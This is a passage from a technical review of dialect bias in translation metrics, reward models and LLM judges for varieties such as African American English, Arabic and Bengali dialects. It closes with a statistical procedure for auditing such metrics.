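BLEU and chrF correlated well with the mean of the two ratings, but XCOMET-XL did not. The four models were almost equally accurate, and nearly all the difference in their mean ratings came from EuroLLM's tendency to answer in Modern Standard Arabic. The correlations therefore mainly show whether a metric gives EuroLLM a low score for using the wrong variety. They are useful evidence about a metric's sensitivity to dialect, but they can't establish which metric best detects mistranslations.

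BLEU scores were also very low, even where the ranking was sensible. GPT-4.1 mini scored 23.6 out of 100 on BLEU for Egyptian Arabic over the full test data, although its translations scored 96.3 for accuracy in the human check. Someone who saw only the BLEU score would think the system was close to useless. The score would have been even lower if the references had not been in Egyptian or the researchers had not standardised some spellings before scoring.

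BLEU can favour the standard variety when the reference translations are close to it. In *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* (2026), general translation systems scored higher on BLEU and chrF++ than a model built for dialects. The paper attributes this to references that were mostly close to Modern Standard Arabic, which the general systems tended to write. That is plausible, but the paper supports it only with selected examples and a language model's judgments of dialect. It has no ratings from native speakers, so real translation errors could explain some of the dialect model's lower scores.

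In *LQM* (2026), a study of seven Arabic dialects, people marked errors and weighted them by severity. Their marks correlated at only 0.289 with spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts matching sequences of word pieces. When systems translated into a dialect, most errors concerned the choice of variety or other social aspects of language, which such a count measures poorly.

Some evidence also favours the COMET family. According to *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation* (2025), an earlier study of Lebanese Arabic found that the largest reference-free xCOMET model agreed best with human judgments. This need not contradict the Egyptian result. If the study evaluated translation from Lebanese into English, the metric had to process dialect input but scored only English output.

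Translation from a standard variety into a dialect of the same language is also hard to score, because most of the words may stay the same. A system asked to turn "they are walking too fast" into AAE could return the sentence unchanged and still score 0.89 on a metric that counts shared words. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) proposes separate measures of dialect fidelity for Korean because metrics based on word sequences can reward such copying.

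Bengali dialects have no fixed spelling, and writers differ in where they put spaces. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phrase meaning "does not feel good", which people write as either three words or one. If the reference has three words and the output has one, no word matches, so BLEU is 0 and the word error rate is 100%, although the characters are identical. Plain chrF would give a perfect score because it ignores spaces, but would still penalise a different spelling.

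Sami and colleagues compared several metrics with the ratings of native speakers, who judged 125 translations without knowing the automatic scores. Scores from language models matched the speakers' ratings more closely than BLEU, word error rate and the other older metrics did. The models were instructed to ignore spacing and accept any spelling with the same pronunciation, so part of their advantage may come from rules that developers could also build into a simpler metric.

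## Reward models and language-model judges, 2024 to 2026

A question to a chatbot can have thousands of good answers, so there is rarely a single reference answer to compare a reply with. Developers instead score replies with a reward model, which learns from people's preferences, or an LLM judge, which follows written instructions. They also use both scores to train new models, so a bias in the scores can change what a chatbot writes.

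### How a preference becomes a reward

To build a reward model, a developer shows people a prompt and two replies and asks which reply is better. The reward model learns to give each reply a number, r, so that the differences between the numbers predict people's choices. In the most common form, the predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B for prompt x is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))).

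If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reply's reward is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. The formula does not account for why raters chose a reply. If they mostly chose replies in Standard American English (SAE), SAE forms will tend to raise the reward, whether the raters disliked African American English or the better replies happened to be in SAE.

During training, the chatbot becomes more likely to write replies with high rewards. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. Suppose a reply could be in AAE or SAE with the same meaning, and the reward model scores the SAE version higher by g. If training reaches its ideal solution, the odds of the AAE version change as follows:

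new odds = old odds × e^(−g/β).

If the two versions start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.2 with β at 0.1 cuts the AAE version's share from 50% to 12%. Real training doesn't fully reach this theoretical optimum, but a small, consistent reward gap can still nearly remove a dialect from a chatbot's replies.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the preference data. The logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities serves as its reward, and the chatbot learns any bias in the preferences directly.

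### Choosing between two AAE replies

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, some of them DPO models, on RewardBench, a benchmark whose items each have a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. They removed the programming items, leaving 1,843, and made AAE versions of the remaining prompts and replies. They used the rules from VALUE to change the grammar and a second program, PhonATe, to respell words to reflect AAE pronunciation.

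A reward model is right about an item if it scores the better reply higher. All 17 models were right less often in African American English. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, or about 74 items, and the drops for individual models ranged from 1 to 7 points. Twelve of the drops were statistically significant.

Both replies to an AAE prompt were also in AAE, so a model that took a fixed number of points off for dialect would have lost no accuracy. These models lost accuracy because they were worse at telling a good reply from a bad one in AAE. One model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored the reply with the PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another gave the higher score to a cautious answer about blood test results in SAE, but to an eager offer to interpret them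 in AAE.

Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of AAE in preference data explains part of the 4-point loss. That is plausible, but unnatural rule-generated text may also contribute. AAE-speaking linguistics students who checked PhonATe's output rated it 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Without a test on equally unnatural SAE, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from AAE and how much from the unnatural text.

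### Rule-made and human-written pairs

Mire and colleagues also compared the rewards for SAE texts with those for their AAE versions. They report the gap as an effect size, Cohen's d. For paired texts, this is usually

d = average difference in reward ÷ standard deviation of the differences.

A positive d means that the model scores SAE text higher on average. If the score differences are normally distributed, the SAE text scores higher in 67% of pairs when d is 0.44 and in 85% when d is 1.03.

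| Comparison | Texts | Lowest d | Highest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE text and its AAE version | Rule-made AAE | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| SAE text and its AAE version | Human-written | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| SAE and AAE replies to an SAE prompt | Rule-made AAE | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| SAE and AAE replies to an AAE prompt | Rule-made AAE | 0.34 | 0.85 |

On the rule-made texts, every model favoured SAE by a wide margin. This general preference did not appear on 2,365 human-written pairs, where six models significantly favoured SAE, nine significantly favoured AAE, and two showed no clear preference. The average effect size on these pairs was −0.07, slightly in favour of AAE.

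Neither set of texts fairly represents what a chatbot writes. Most of the human-written pairs are tweets. Mire and colleagues had to score them with an empty prompt, which reward models don't normally receive, so they consider this the weaker test.

The two sets of pairs also differ in which dialect came first. In RewardBench, a program converted SAE originals into AAE. In the human-written pairs, most of the originals are AAE tweets that paid workers rewrote in SAE. If reward models generally give lower scores to rewritten text, this would favour SAE in the first set and AAE in the second, which could explain much of the conflict without any preference between the dialects.

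The last two rows of the table concern whether reward models steer chatbots towards SAE. A reward model that adjusted for the user's dialect should favour SAE replies much less when the prompt is in AAE, but the average effect size fell only from 0.62 to 0.57. Training on such rewards would push a chatbot towards SAE whichever variety the user wrote in, although this evidence also depends on replies generated by rules.

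Steering towards SAE may not always be a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE. Rewarding a model for copying the user's dialect could therefore go against what many AAE speakers want.

### Rewards when only the question changes

Yang ran a different experiment on ten reward models from three developers. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after an SAE question from ReDial and once after its AAE version. A model that responded only to meaning would give the answer the same reward both times.

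Eight of the ten had an average gap that was statistically distinguishable from zero. The gaps were small, with effect sizes of at most 0.25, and their direction depended on the task:

| Task | Average reward after SAE question minus reward after AAE question |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

The gap also changed direction between two related models from one developer. It was +0.41 for a reward model built on the base version of Llama 8B and −0.19 for one built on the version trained to follow instructions.

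Yang then scored single words and word pieces as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", got higher rewards than those found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes that reward models do not penalise dialect words as such. But the two lists don't match in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety. This is good evidence against a blanket penalty on dialect spellings, but weak evidence that reward models prefer them.

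Yang's main experiment scored only correct answers, so it can't show whether a question's dialect would affect the chatbot in training. If a reward model gives every reply to an AAE question 0.4 points less, the ranking of the replies and the ideal solution above stay the same. To affect the chatbot, the dialect has to change the gap between a good reply and a bad one. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test can show whether it does, and it found a loss of accuracy in every model.

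Together, the two studies show that dialect changes the scores reward models give to texts with the same meaning. The direction depends on the model, the task and how the researchers made the pairs, so the results do not support a general claim that reward models are biased against AAE. Reward models also seem to be less accurate when the prompt and replies are all in AAE. Neither study tested natural replies to natural AAE prompts with preferences from AAE speakers. Both used open reward models, so it is unknown whether companies' private models have the same faults.

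### How a judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge needs no preference data of its own. A developer gives a language model a reply and a set of criteria and asks for a score, or shows it two replies and asks which is better. A preference for the standard variety can come from the criteria, as it can with human graders, and also from the model's training.

Some faults of these judges are unrelated to dialect. According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), early research found that judges were sensitive to the order of the replies and favoured longer replies and their own writing. The same research found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time in English, which encouraged its use elsewhere. The survey identified 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, and many of those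 relied on a single judge.

Comparing two texts directly may increase dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression. They used 2,019 pairs of AAE tweets and SAE rewrites, the same pairs that make up most of Mire and colleagues' human-written data. The models rated the AAE tweets less favourably. The gap was larger when they saw both versions together, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. Without dialect labels, seeing both versions did not consistently widen the gap in other versions of Llama, so this effect may not hold for every judge.

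Reward models had no consistent preference on largely the same tweets, possibly because a general reward for a text need not match a rating of how intelligent it sounds. A developer who has a judge score "professional tone" or "clarity" may therefore find more dialect bias than one who has it score whether the answer is right.

Training the models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores reduced the gap for some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but did not reliably reduce it when they rated tweets side by side. An audit that only has a judge score texts one at a time could therefore miss bias that appears when the judge compares them.

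Models differ in which variety they choose when they have to pick one, so replacing one judge with another could reverse the direction of the bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also gave models a multiple-choice version of its test, with an AAE context and one continuation in each variety. Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the AAE one 63.4% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose each about half the time, whether the context was in AAE or SAE.

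Similar effects appear outside English. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six language models rated texts by non-native writers lower than texts by native writers, without any information about who wrote them. Human raters did the same. Lower marks for fluency may be fair, since learners make mistakes, but the lower marks for warmth are harder to defend.

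### Consistency and accuracy across varieties

A fair judge should give the same verdict on the same content in any variety. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024), an early test of this, had three small language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties from ten groups of related languages. Translation software or rewriting rules produced most of the dialect versions. Average dialect consistency was 96.2%, but agreement with human ratings was only 49.2%.

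The consistency figure can be high even when the verdicts change. For each dialect, Faisal and colleagues took the difference between the judge's accuracy in the standard variety and in the dialect, then averaged these differences and subtracted the result from 1. If a judge is right about only the first half of the statements in the standard variety and only the second half in the dialect, its accuracy is 50% both times. Its consistency is therefore 100%, although it is never right about the same statement in both.

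They concluded that judges were slightly less consistent across dialects than across languages, where consistency was 99.4%. But the dialect and language figures are not comparable, because the language figure is 1 minus the variance of the accuracies. Accuracies of 40% and 60% in two languages have a variance of only 0.01, so their consistency would be 99%. The dialect formula would give 80% for the same gap.

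Comparing verdicts item by item is a stricter test. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this for whole languages using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On one question-answering task, kappa between judges' English verdicts and their Spanish or German verdicts ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, and Spanish and German were among the more consistent languages. Judges that vary this much between major standard languages need checking before anyone relies on them for a dialect.

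### Checking a judge against Bengali speakers

Sami and colleagues did check their judges, using the 125 translations into five Bengali dialects that native speakers had rated. The main measure of agreement was the concordance correlation coefficient:

2ρσ₁σ₂ ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²).

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, and the σs and μs are the standard deviations and averages of the two sets of scores. Unlike ρ, the coefficient falls when one scorer is generally harsher than the other.

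| Scoring method | Ordinary correlation with speakers | Concordance with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B as judge | 0.524 | 0.506 |
| GPT-OSS 120B as judge | 0.455 | 0.395 |
| chrF | 0.470 | 0.186 |
| BLEU | 0.401 | 0.065 |

The judges are far ahead of chrF on concordance, but on ordinary correlation chrF is slightly better than GPT-OSS and not far behind Gemma. Much of the judges' advantage therefore comes from using the scale as people do, and a developer could give chrF much of that advantage by rescaling its scores. The gap between Gemma and chrF in ordinary correlation is also small for a sample of 125. Choosing an LLM judge was reasonable, but the claim that older metrics fail completely is too strong.

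Agreement varied a lot between dialects. Gemma's concordance was 0.729 for Mymensingh and 0.186 for Noakhali, based on 25 translations each. In one Noakhali example, the translation and the reference used different spellings of the word for "one" that stood for the same pronunciation. The speaker gave the translation 10 out of 10, Gemma gave it 7, and GPT-OSS gave it 6. The judges' instructions were to ignore such differences, but a judge can do so only if it recognises that the two spellings sound alike. The instructions also capped the score at 7 for one inaccurate word and at 6 for two, so a single misjudged spelling could lower the score by three points.

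For their main benchmark, Sami and colleagues put the same 400 questions to 19 language models in standard Bengali and nine dialects, and asked for every answer in standard Bengali. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each answer to a dialect question against the tested model's own answer to the standard version. Average scores ranged from 5.44 out of 10 for Chittagong to 7.68 for Tangail. Both answers were in standard Bengali, so bias against dialect spelling in the answers can't explain the gap.

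GPT-OSS 20B agreed closely with Gemini on these grades (concordance 0.861), so the grades don't depend heavily on one judge, but two judges can make the same mistake. The human checks are better evidence. People reviewed samples of Gemini's grades at each confidence level it reported, disagreed with some of the less confident grades, and then re-examined all grades at those levels.

### Judges in four English dialects and West Frisian

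The low agreement for Noakhali could mean that the judge was poor or that the speakers' own ratings were hard to predict. To study this problem, Li and de Wynter had five language models grade answers that three native speakers of each variety had graded by the same criteria. Besides AAE and Cornish English, the study covered Yorkshire English, Geordie (the dialect of Newcastle) and West Frisian, a language closely related to English. The second column gives the speakers' agreement with each other, where 1 is perfect.

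| Variety | Agreement among speakers | Answers speakers accepted, % | Average accuracy of judges, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 0.98 | 91.8 | 83.7 |
| Yorkshire English | 0.96 | 96.7 | 79.6 |
| Geordie | 0.67 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 27.7 | 76.6 |
| Cornish English | 0.51 | 40.4 | 55.5 |

The acceptance rates are averages over the four models that wrote the answers, and the judges may have graded a slightly different mix of answers.

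Li and de Wynter conclude that language-model judges perform better on varieties whose speakers agree more with one another. That is true of the four English dialects but not of West Frisian. Its speakers agreed less than Geordie speakers did, yet the judges were much more accurate on West Frisian than on Geordie.

Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline, such as the score from always giving the more common verdict. Accepting every AAE answer would be right about 92% of the time, while the judges averaged 84%. In Yorkshire English, accepting every answer would score about 97%, while the judges averaged 80%. West Frisian was the only variety in which the judges clearly beat this baseline on average. In Cornish English, GPT-5-mini correctly accepted none of the good answers, yet its accuracy was 54.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 54.7%.

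Disagreement among the speakers can't explain most of the Cornish result. Their agreement score of 0.51 corresponds to about 76% raw agreement if half the answers were good. If each speaker made independent mistakes at the rate this implies, a majority of three would be right about 94% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match the majority that often, and the actual judges matched it much less often.

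Li and de Wynter also trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on the speakers' verdicts. Its accuracy on a test set of 203 answers rose from 87.2% to 91.6% in AAE, and from 84.2% to 96.0% in Yorkshire English. The model may have gained accuracy only by learning that speakers usually accept the answers. If a share p of the answers is good, a judge that accepts every answer has an accuracy of p and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). With p at 0.916 and 0.960, its F1 scores would be 95.6 and 98.0, the same as the trained judge's.

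The gain in Cornish English, from 55.2% to 70.0%, is more convincing because a judge that always gave the same verdict could not produce both that accuracy and the reported F1 of 67.0. Training on verdicts from speakers also worked better than adding examples labelled by a language model. For a dialect with few speakers, a modest number of human ratings may therefore help more than a large amount of synthetic data.

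### What speakers want in a reply

Grading dialect output is especially difficult because the judge has to know which forms belong to the dialect. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked 17 language models to identify the dialect of conversations in nine national varieties of English. Even the best were right about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in 33% of cases and called it American in 31%. A judge that can't distinguish the two has little basis for deciding whether a reply is good Canadian English.

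Oh and colleagues used separate LLM judges for spelling, vocabulary and grammar. Each judge labelled a reply valid, invalid or not applicable, and the score excluded replies labelled not applicable. This favoured weak models. For example, when a small model replied in Tagalog to a request for Philippine English, the judges often labelled the reply not applicable instead of invalid.

Suppose one system writes 60 valid replies, 20 invalid and 20 without any relevant forms, while another writes 30 valid, 5 invalid and 65 of gibberish. If the judges also abstain on the gibberish, the second system scores 86% and the first 75%. Oh and colleagues concluded that the judges were reliable enough only for rough comparisons, and used a multiple-choice test instead. They don't report how often the judges agreed with speakers, so the size of the problem is unknown.

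They also question what a judge should reward. Linguists and native speakers marked which grammatical features of each dialect a chatbot should use in its replies. Depending on the dialect, they rejected up to 90% of the features listed in eWAVE, the database behind many rewriting programs. For example, a chatbot should understand an Australian who writes "youse", but most Australians may not want it to write "youse" back.

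Speakers of six dialects compared two versions of the same chatbot replies. One version used dialect features typical of users, and the other used only the features approved for a chatbot. Speakers preferred the version limited to approved features in 80.65% of pairs and the other version in 4.23%. Preference for the limited version ranged from 53% for Indian English to 99% for Irish English.

The instructions may have influenced these results. Nigerian annotators read that "it is important that the models respond in a grammatically correct manner", and raters in a companion experiment read that a model generally should not use nonstandard constructions. Such guidance would make raters more likely to reject dialect grammar, whatever their own preferences. The fuller version was also exaggerated in places, so some raters may have objected to the density of dialect features.

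The restrained replies kept local spelling and vocabulary, such as "hot press", the Irish term for a linen closet, so preferring them did not mean preferring SAE. The dialects did not include AAE. Still, the results give developers good reason not to reward a chatbot for copying all of a user's grammar.

### A reward for dialect features

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, tested what happens when a reward encourages dialect. To get three small language models to write Australian, Indian or Northern British English, they first trained each model on a large collection of English from 18 regions, then on replies that a rule-based program had rewritten in the target dialect. Finally, they compared three training methods: DPO, which used pairs of dialect and standard replies, and GRPO and GSPO, which used a reward.

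The reward had three parts. A classifier looked for the target dialect's features, from 20 for Australian English to 38 for Indian English, and this part had a weight of 80%. The other 20% came from COMET and a second measure of similarity in meaning to an existing reply. If the classifier gives feature i a probability pᵢ of being present, the dialect part is

log(1 + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ).

GRPO raised the feature measure most in all three models. But when people picked the most dialectal of Llama's replies from the three methods, they chose DPO most often for Indian and Northern British English, and GSPO most often for Australian English. GRPO came last in this comparison. A separate linguistic analysis found that GRPO also produced the fewest visible dialect markers, most clearly in Llama and Qwen.

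Painter and colleagues point out that eWAVE records which forms exist in a variety, not which ones make a text sound like it. Many features occur in several dialects, so a reply can contain a lot of them without sounding Australian. Another possible reason is that the formula adds up the classifier's probabilities for each feature. Twenty features with a 10% chance each add 2 to the sum, as do two features that are certainly present. A model could therefore get the same reward for many vague hints of dialect as for two clear dialect forms.

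The human evidence is limited. Two annotators per dialect judged answers to 25 prompts, and for Australian English their agreement was barely above chance. When they compared replies from the GRPO stage directly with those from the stage before it, about half of the judgements were ties. These results show that a higher feature count did not bring a clear improvement, but they are too weak to rank the methods firmly.

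The same study shows how a checklist can change an LLM judge's verdict. Annotators and Phi-4 compared replies from a model trained on dialect text with those from an ordinary version of the same model. Phi-4 did this once without help and once with a list of the dialect's features in its instructions. These are the percentages of comparisons in which each chose the dialect-trained model, leaving out the annotators' ties:

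| Dialect | Annotators | Phi-4 without list | Phi-4 with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian English | 48 | 43 | 81 |
| Indian English | 84 | 71 | 96 |
| Northern British English | 87 | 32 | 60 |

The list raised Phi-4's preference for the dialect-trained model by 25 to 38 points. This moved its preferences closer to the annotators' for Northern British English but much further from them for Australian English. In another comparison, Phi-4 chose the model trained for Australian English over a general one every time, with or without the list, while the annotators chose it 34% of the time.

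Counting dialect features also rewards replies that overuse them. One of the Australian replies with heavier dialect in DialectLLM recommends roadside restaurants as "your most best bet". The double superlative would raise that reply's score, but Australian speakers preferred the replies with lighter dialect in 80% of pairs.

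## How to audit a metric for dialect bias

Before testing a metric for bias, a developer has to write down what the score should measure, because a reply full of Australian dialect features may suit a novelist writing dialogue but irritate a tourist who wants directions. Once that goal is written down, the same audit procedure works for word error rates, translation metrics, reward models and LLM judges.

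### Choosing what the score measures

The aim decides what a fair metric does with a matched pair:

| What the score measures | Fair result for a matched pair |
|---|---|
| Meaning, in any variety | Equal scores |
| Fit to a requested variety | A higher score for the text in that variety, whichever it is |
| Command of the standard | A higher score for the standard text, for differences that the guidelines list |

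A metric should score meaning when people need correct information. In a reply about a medicine, for example, the dose has to be right, and "you taking too much" warns an AAE speaker as well as "you are taking too much" does. A score for meaning alone also lets a developer compare how well a product serves different groups.

Whether a text fits a particular variety matters when someone has asked for that variety. If a company orders Brazilian Portuguese subtitles, European Portuguese ones don't meet the request, however accurate they are. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans and had 228 annotate AAE written by language models. The participants wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. Given suitable prompts and examples, the models produced AAE that participants found about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech, so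 it is reasonable to expect a model to meet a request for it.

There is also a good case for scoring command of the standard. Learners need it for exams, and a publisher may want one style that readers in many places know. Many dialect speakers want the standard too. Participants in Sandoval and colleagues' study tended to prefer mainstream US English as the default in formal settings, and were more interested in AAE in informal ones. *Finding A Voice* (2025) found that text chatbots using AAE did no better than SAE ones, even among AAE speakers, although users preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. Its participants judged other people's conversations, so they might react differently to a chatbot they used themselves.

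These preferences are a good reason to make SAE the default for a bank's chatbot, but they don't justify a lower accuracy score for a correct answer in AAE, or a lower score for using AAE when the user requested it. A developer who needs both accuracy and SAE should report two scores, because a single "quality" score doesn't show how many points an answer loses for each dialect form.

The instructions to raters must also state the aim. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), raters scored the naturalness of Japanese-accented English under four different instructions. Stronger accents went with lower scores under all four, but the link was generally weakest when raters were told to judge how natural the speech was *as non-native speech*. If a developer asks only for "naturalness", each rater has to decide whether an accent makes speech less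 natural.

The rest of the procedure is for a score that should measure meaning in any variety. The steps are the same for the other two aims, but the expected result changes as shown in the table.

### Building matched pairs

The pairs should resemble what the metric scores in practice, such as chatbot replies with their prompts. Half should start as SAE texts that speakers of the dialect rewrite, and half as dialect texts rewritten in SAE. Otherwise, a general penalty for rewritten text could look like a preference for one variety. If the metric uses references, neither text in a pair should be the reference, because an exact copy of the reference gets a perfect score.

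Speakers then check the pairs. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of whether translation metrics mark down longer translations, is a good model. Two annotators saw each source text with a longer and a shorter translation, both unlabelled, and independently judged whether the translations were equally good. The study kept a pair only if both said yes, which removed 92 of 1,851 pairs that had already passed automatic checks.

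Asking checkers whether the two texts in a dialect pair are of "equal quality" is risky. A checker who thinks AAE is incorrect would reject good pairs, and the remaining pairs would contain few of the features that a metric is likely to penalise. It is safer to ask whether the two texts mean the same thing and whether a speaker of the relevant variety might write each one.

Software can produce more pairs, but it can also change their meaning. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* built its corpus by using a language model to translate 17,479 real AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the results. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning was equivalent, and in 79.6% they agreed on whether the back-translated AAE was natural. These figures measure how often the speakers agreed, not how many of the pairs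 were good.

The back-translations provide a further check on any system that returns a label or verdict. If y is its answer to each version, the paper calculates

P(y for AAE = y for SAE | y for AAE = y for back-translated AAE),

using only back-translations that the speakers found natural. This leaves out texts whose label changed after a round trip through translation, where a difference between AAE and SAE might be the translator's fault. In a test of sentiment labels, Gemma 3 agreed with itself on 84.9% of all AAE and SAE pairs and on 86.6% of the filtered ones, with a margin of about 3 points on the second figure. Poor translation therefore seems to explain little of its inconsistency. The filter also favours easy texts, on which a model's answers are stable, so the remaining 13.4% may understate the problem.

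### Adding three controls

A lower score for the dialect text could be a reaction to any change in wording. To find out, the auditor makes three more versions of each SAE text:

| Version | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAE original | They are walking too fast | |
| AAE version | They walking too fast | Does dialect change the score? |
| SAE paraphrase | They're walking too fast | Would any rewording do the same? |
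| Character noise | They are wakling too fast | Would any unfamiliar spelling do the same? |
| Meaning-changing edit | They are walking too slow | How much does a real error cost? |

The paraphrase should change the text about as much as the dialect version does. If the AAE version of a question is casual, the SAE paraphrase should be too. The two should also be about the same length, since *Penalizing Length* found that translation metrics give lower scores to longer translations of equal quality. Giving the metrics a reference translation reduced this bias but did not remove it.

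If m is the metric, s the original, p the paraphrase and d the dialect version, the gap due to dialect is

(m(s) − m(d)) − (m(s) − m(p)) = m(p) − m(d).

The auditor leaves out the original and compares two texts that have each been rewritten once. If the original was in the dialect, the auditor needs a paraphrase of it in the dialect to compare with the SAE version.

An auditor can also create the noise with the method Aepli and colleagues used to train metrics on typing errors, which was to change, delete or add one character in 15% of the words. The auditor can adjust that percentage until the noisy text is about as unexpected to a language model as the dialect text, as Lin and colleagues did with ReDial. This control is especially useful for auditing LLM judges. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that these judges give lower scores to text in languages with little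 training data, and that they may favour text that is more predictable to them over text that is factually better.

If noise lowers the score as much as dialect does, the metric probably penalises unfamiliar text in general, and more varied training data might help. The result is still unfair to dialect speakers, who use these unfamiliar forms regularly and correctly. If dialect lowers the score much more than noise does, the metric has probably learned something about the dialect itself, such as raters' low marks for it.

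The auditor can judge the size of the gap by comparing it with the score drop caused by a meaning-changing edit. A gap of 0.03 is large if making a statement false lowers the score by only 0.02. Speakers should confirm that each edit changes the meaning, because deleting a minor detail may deserve a smaller penalty than reversing a claim.

An audit must present texts to an LLM judge the same way they are presented in normal use. If the judge normally compares two replies, the audit should also use pairs, and show each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position.

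### How many pairs to test

The auditor calculates the gap for each pair and tests whether the average differs from zero. The number of pairs needed depends on the effect size, Cohen's d, and on the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with 80% power, the number of pairs is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ d)².

For an effect of 0.2, this gives (2.8 ÷ 0.2)² = 196, or about 200 pairs after a small correction.

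| Effect size | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 790 |
| 0.2 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 35 |

*NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language systems, does this calculation from the expected average and spread of the differences. A pilot with 30 pairs can give a rough estimate of both.

Many studies in the field are too small to detect the effects they test for. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that the most common design for human rating studies could not reliably detect small differences between models. Dialect studies often have even less data because speakers are hard to recruit. With the 25 translations per Bengali dialect that Sami and colleagues had, a paired test would reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.6 or more.

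The pairs also have to be independent. Sun and colleagues sometimes had several dialect versions of one English sentence and counted each as a separate data point. Ten versions of one sentence provide less evidence than ten different sentences, so an auditor should average their scores first or use a method that accounts for the grouping. If one person wrote all 200 dialect texts, the result may reflect that person's style.

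A non-significant result doesn't show that the metric is unbiased. To show that a gap is small, the auditor sets a limit in advance, such as an effect size of 0.2, and tests whether the gap is within that limit in both directions. This takes about 215 pairs if the true gap is zero. A sensible limit depends on how the metric is used, because a gap that hardly matters in a report on one system can decide a close competition.

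### Results for each feature

A metric's average penalty across dialect features can be small even when its penalty for one feature is large. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the models' preference for SAE was strongest in tweets with clause-level features, especially negative concord, the use of more than one negative word, as in "ain't nobody". But such tweets can differ from others in topic, tone and other dialect features, so sorting tweets by feature does not isolate that feature's effect.

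Pairs that differ in only one feature isolate that feature. The auditor needs about 200 pairs per feature, and more when running many tests. An auditor who tests ten features at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false "bias" in a fair metric. The Bonferroni correction, which Sun and colleagues used, reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, the level drops to 0.5%, and each feature needs about 335 pairs.

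Few teams can afford 3,350 checked pairs, so they have to choose. Multiplying a feature's likely penalty by how often it occurs in real texts gives a reasonable order of priority. A cheaper option is to take natural sentences that contain several features and fit

gap = δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + error,

where each x counts one feature and each δ is the score it costs. This works only if the features occur in different combinations. If every sentence with a null copula also has a double negative, the data can't show which one lowers the score.

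### Comparing scores with human ratings

Matched pairs show whether dialect changes the score of a text. To find out what this does to real systems, the auditor collects their outputs in both varieties, has speakers rate them, and fits

score = a + bh + cD.

h is the human rating, and D is 1 for dialect outputs and 0 for standard ones. The slope b is the change in score for each rating point, and c is the difference in score between dialect and standard outputs with the same rating.

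Here is an invented example. Speakers rate outputs from 0 to 100, and the fitted equation is

score = 0.50 + 0.004h − 0.08D.

The penalty for dialect is 0.08, and one rating point changes the score by 0.004, so writing in the dialect lowers the score by the same amount as a drop of 0.08 ÷ 0.004 = 20 rating points.

| System | Human rating | Calculation | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes in the dialect | 85 | 0.50 + 0.34 − 0.08 | 0.76 |
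| Writes in the standard | 75 | 0.50 + 0.30 | 0.80 |

The speakers rate the dialect system 10 points higher, but the metric ranks it lower. The metric would also wrongly rank it below any standard system that speakers rate between 65 and 85. Even a dialect system rated a perfect 100 would score only 0.82, below every standard system rated above 80.

Noise in the ratings can distort these figures. If 30% of the variation in ratings within each variety is noise, the estimated slope falls from 0.004 to 0.0028, and the same penalty looks like 29 rating points instead of 20. If the dialect outputs are also 10 points worse on average, the noise adds a false penalty of 0.012. Averaging several raters' scores for each text reduces both errors.

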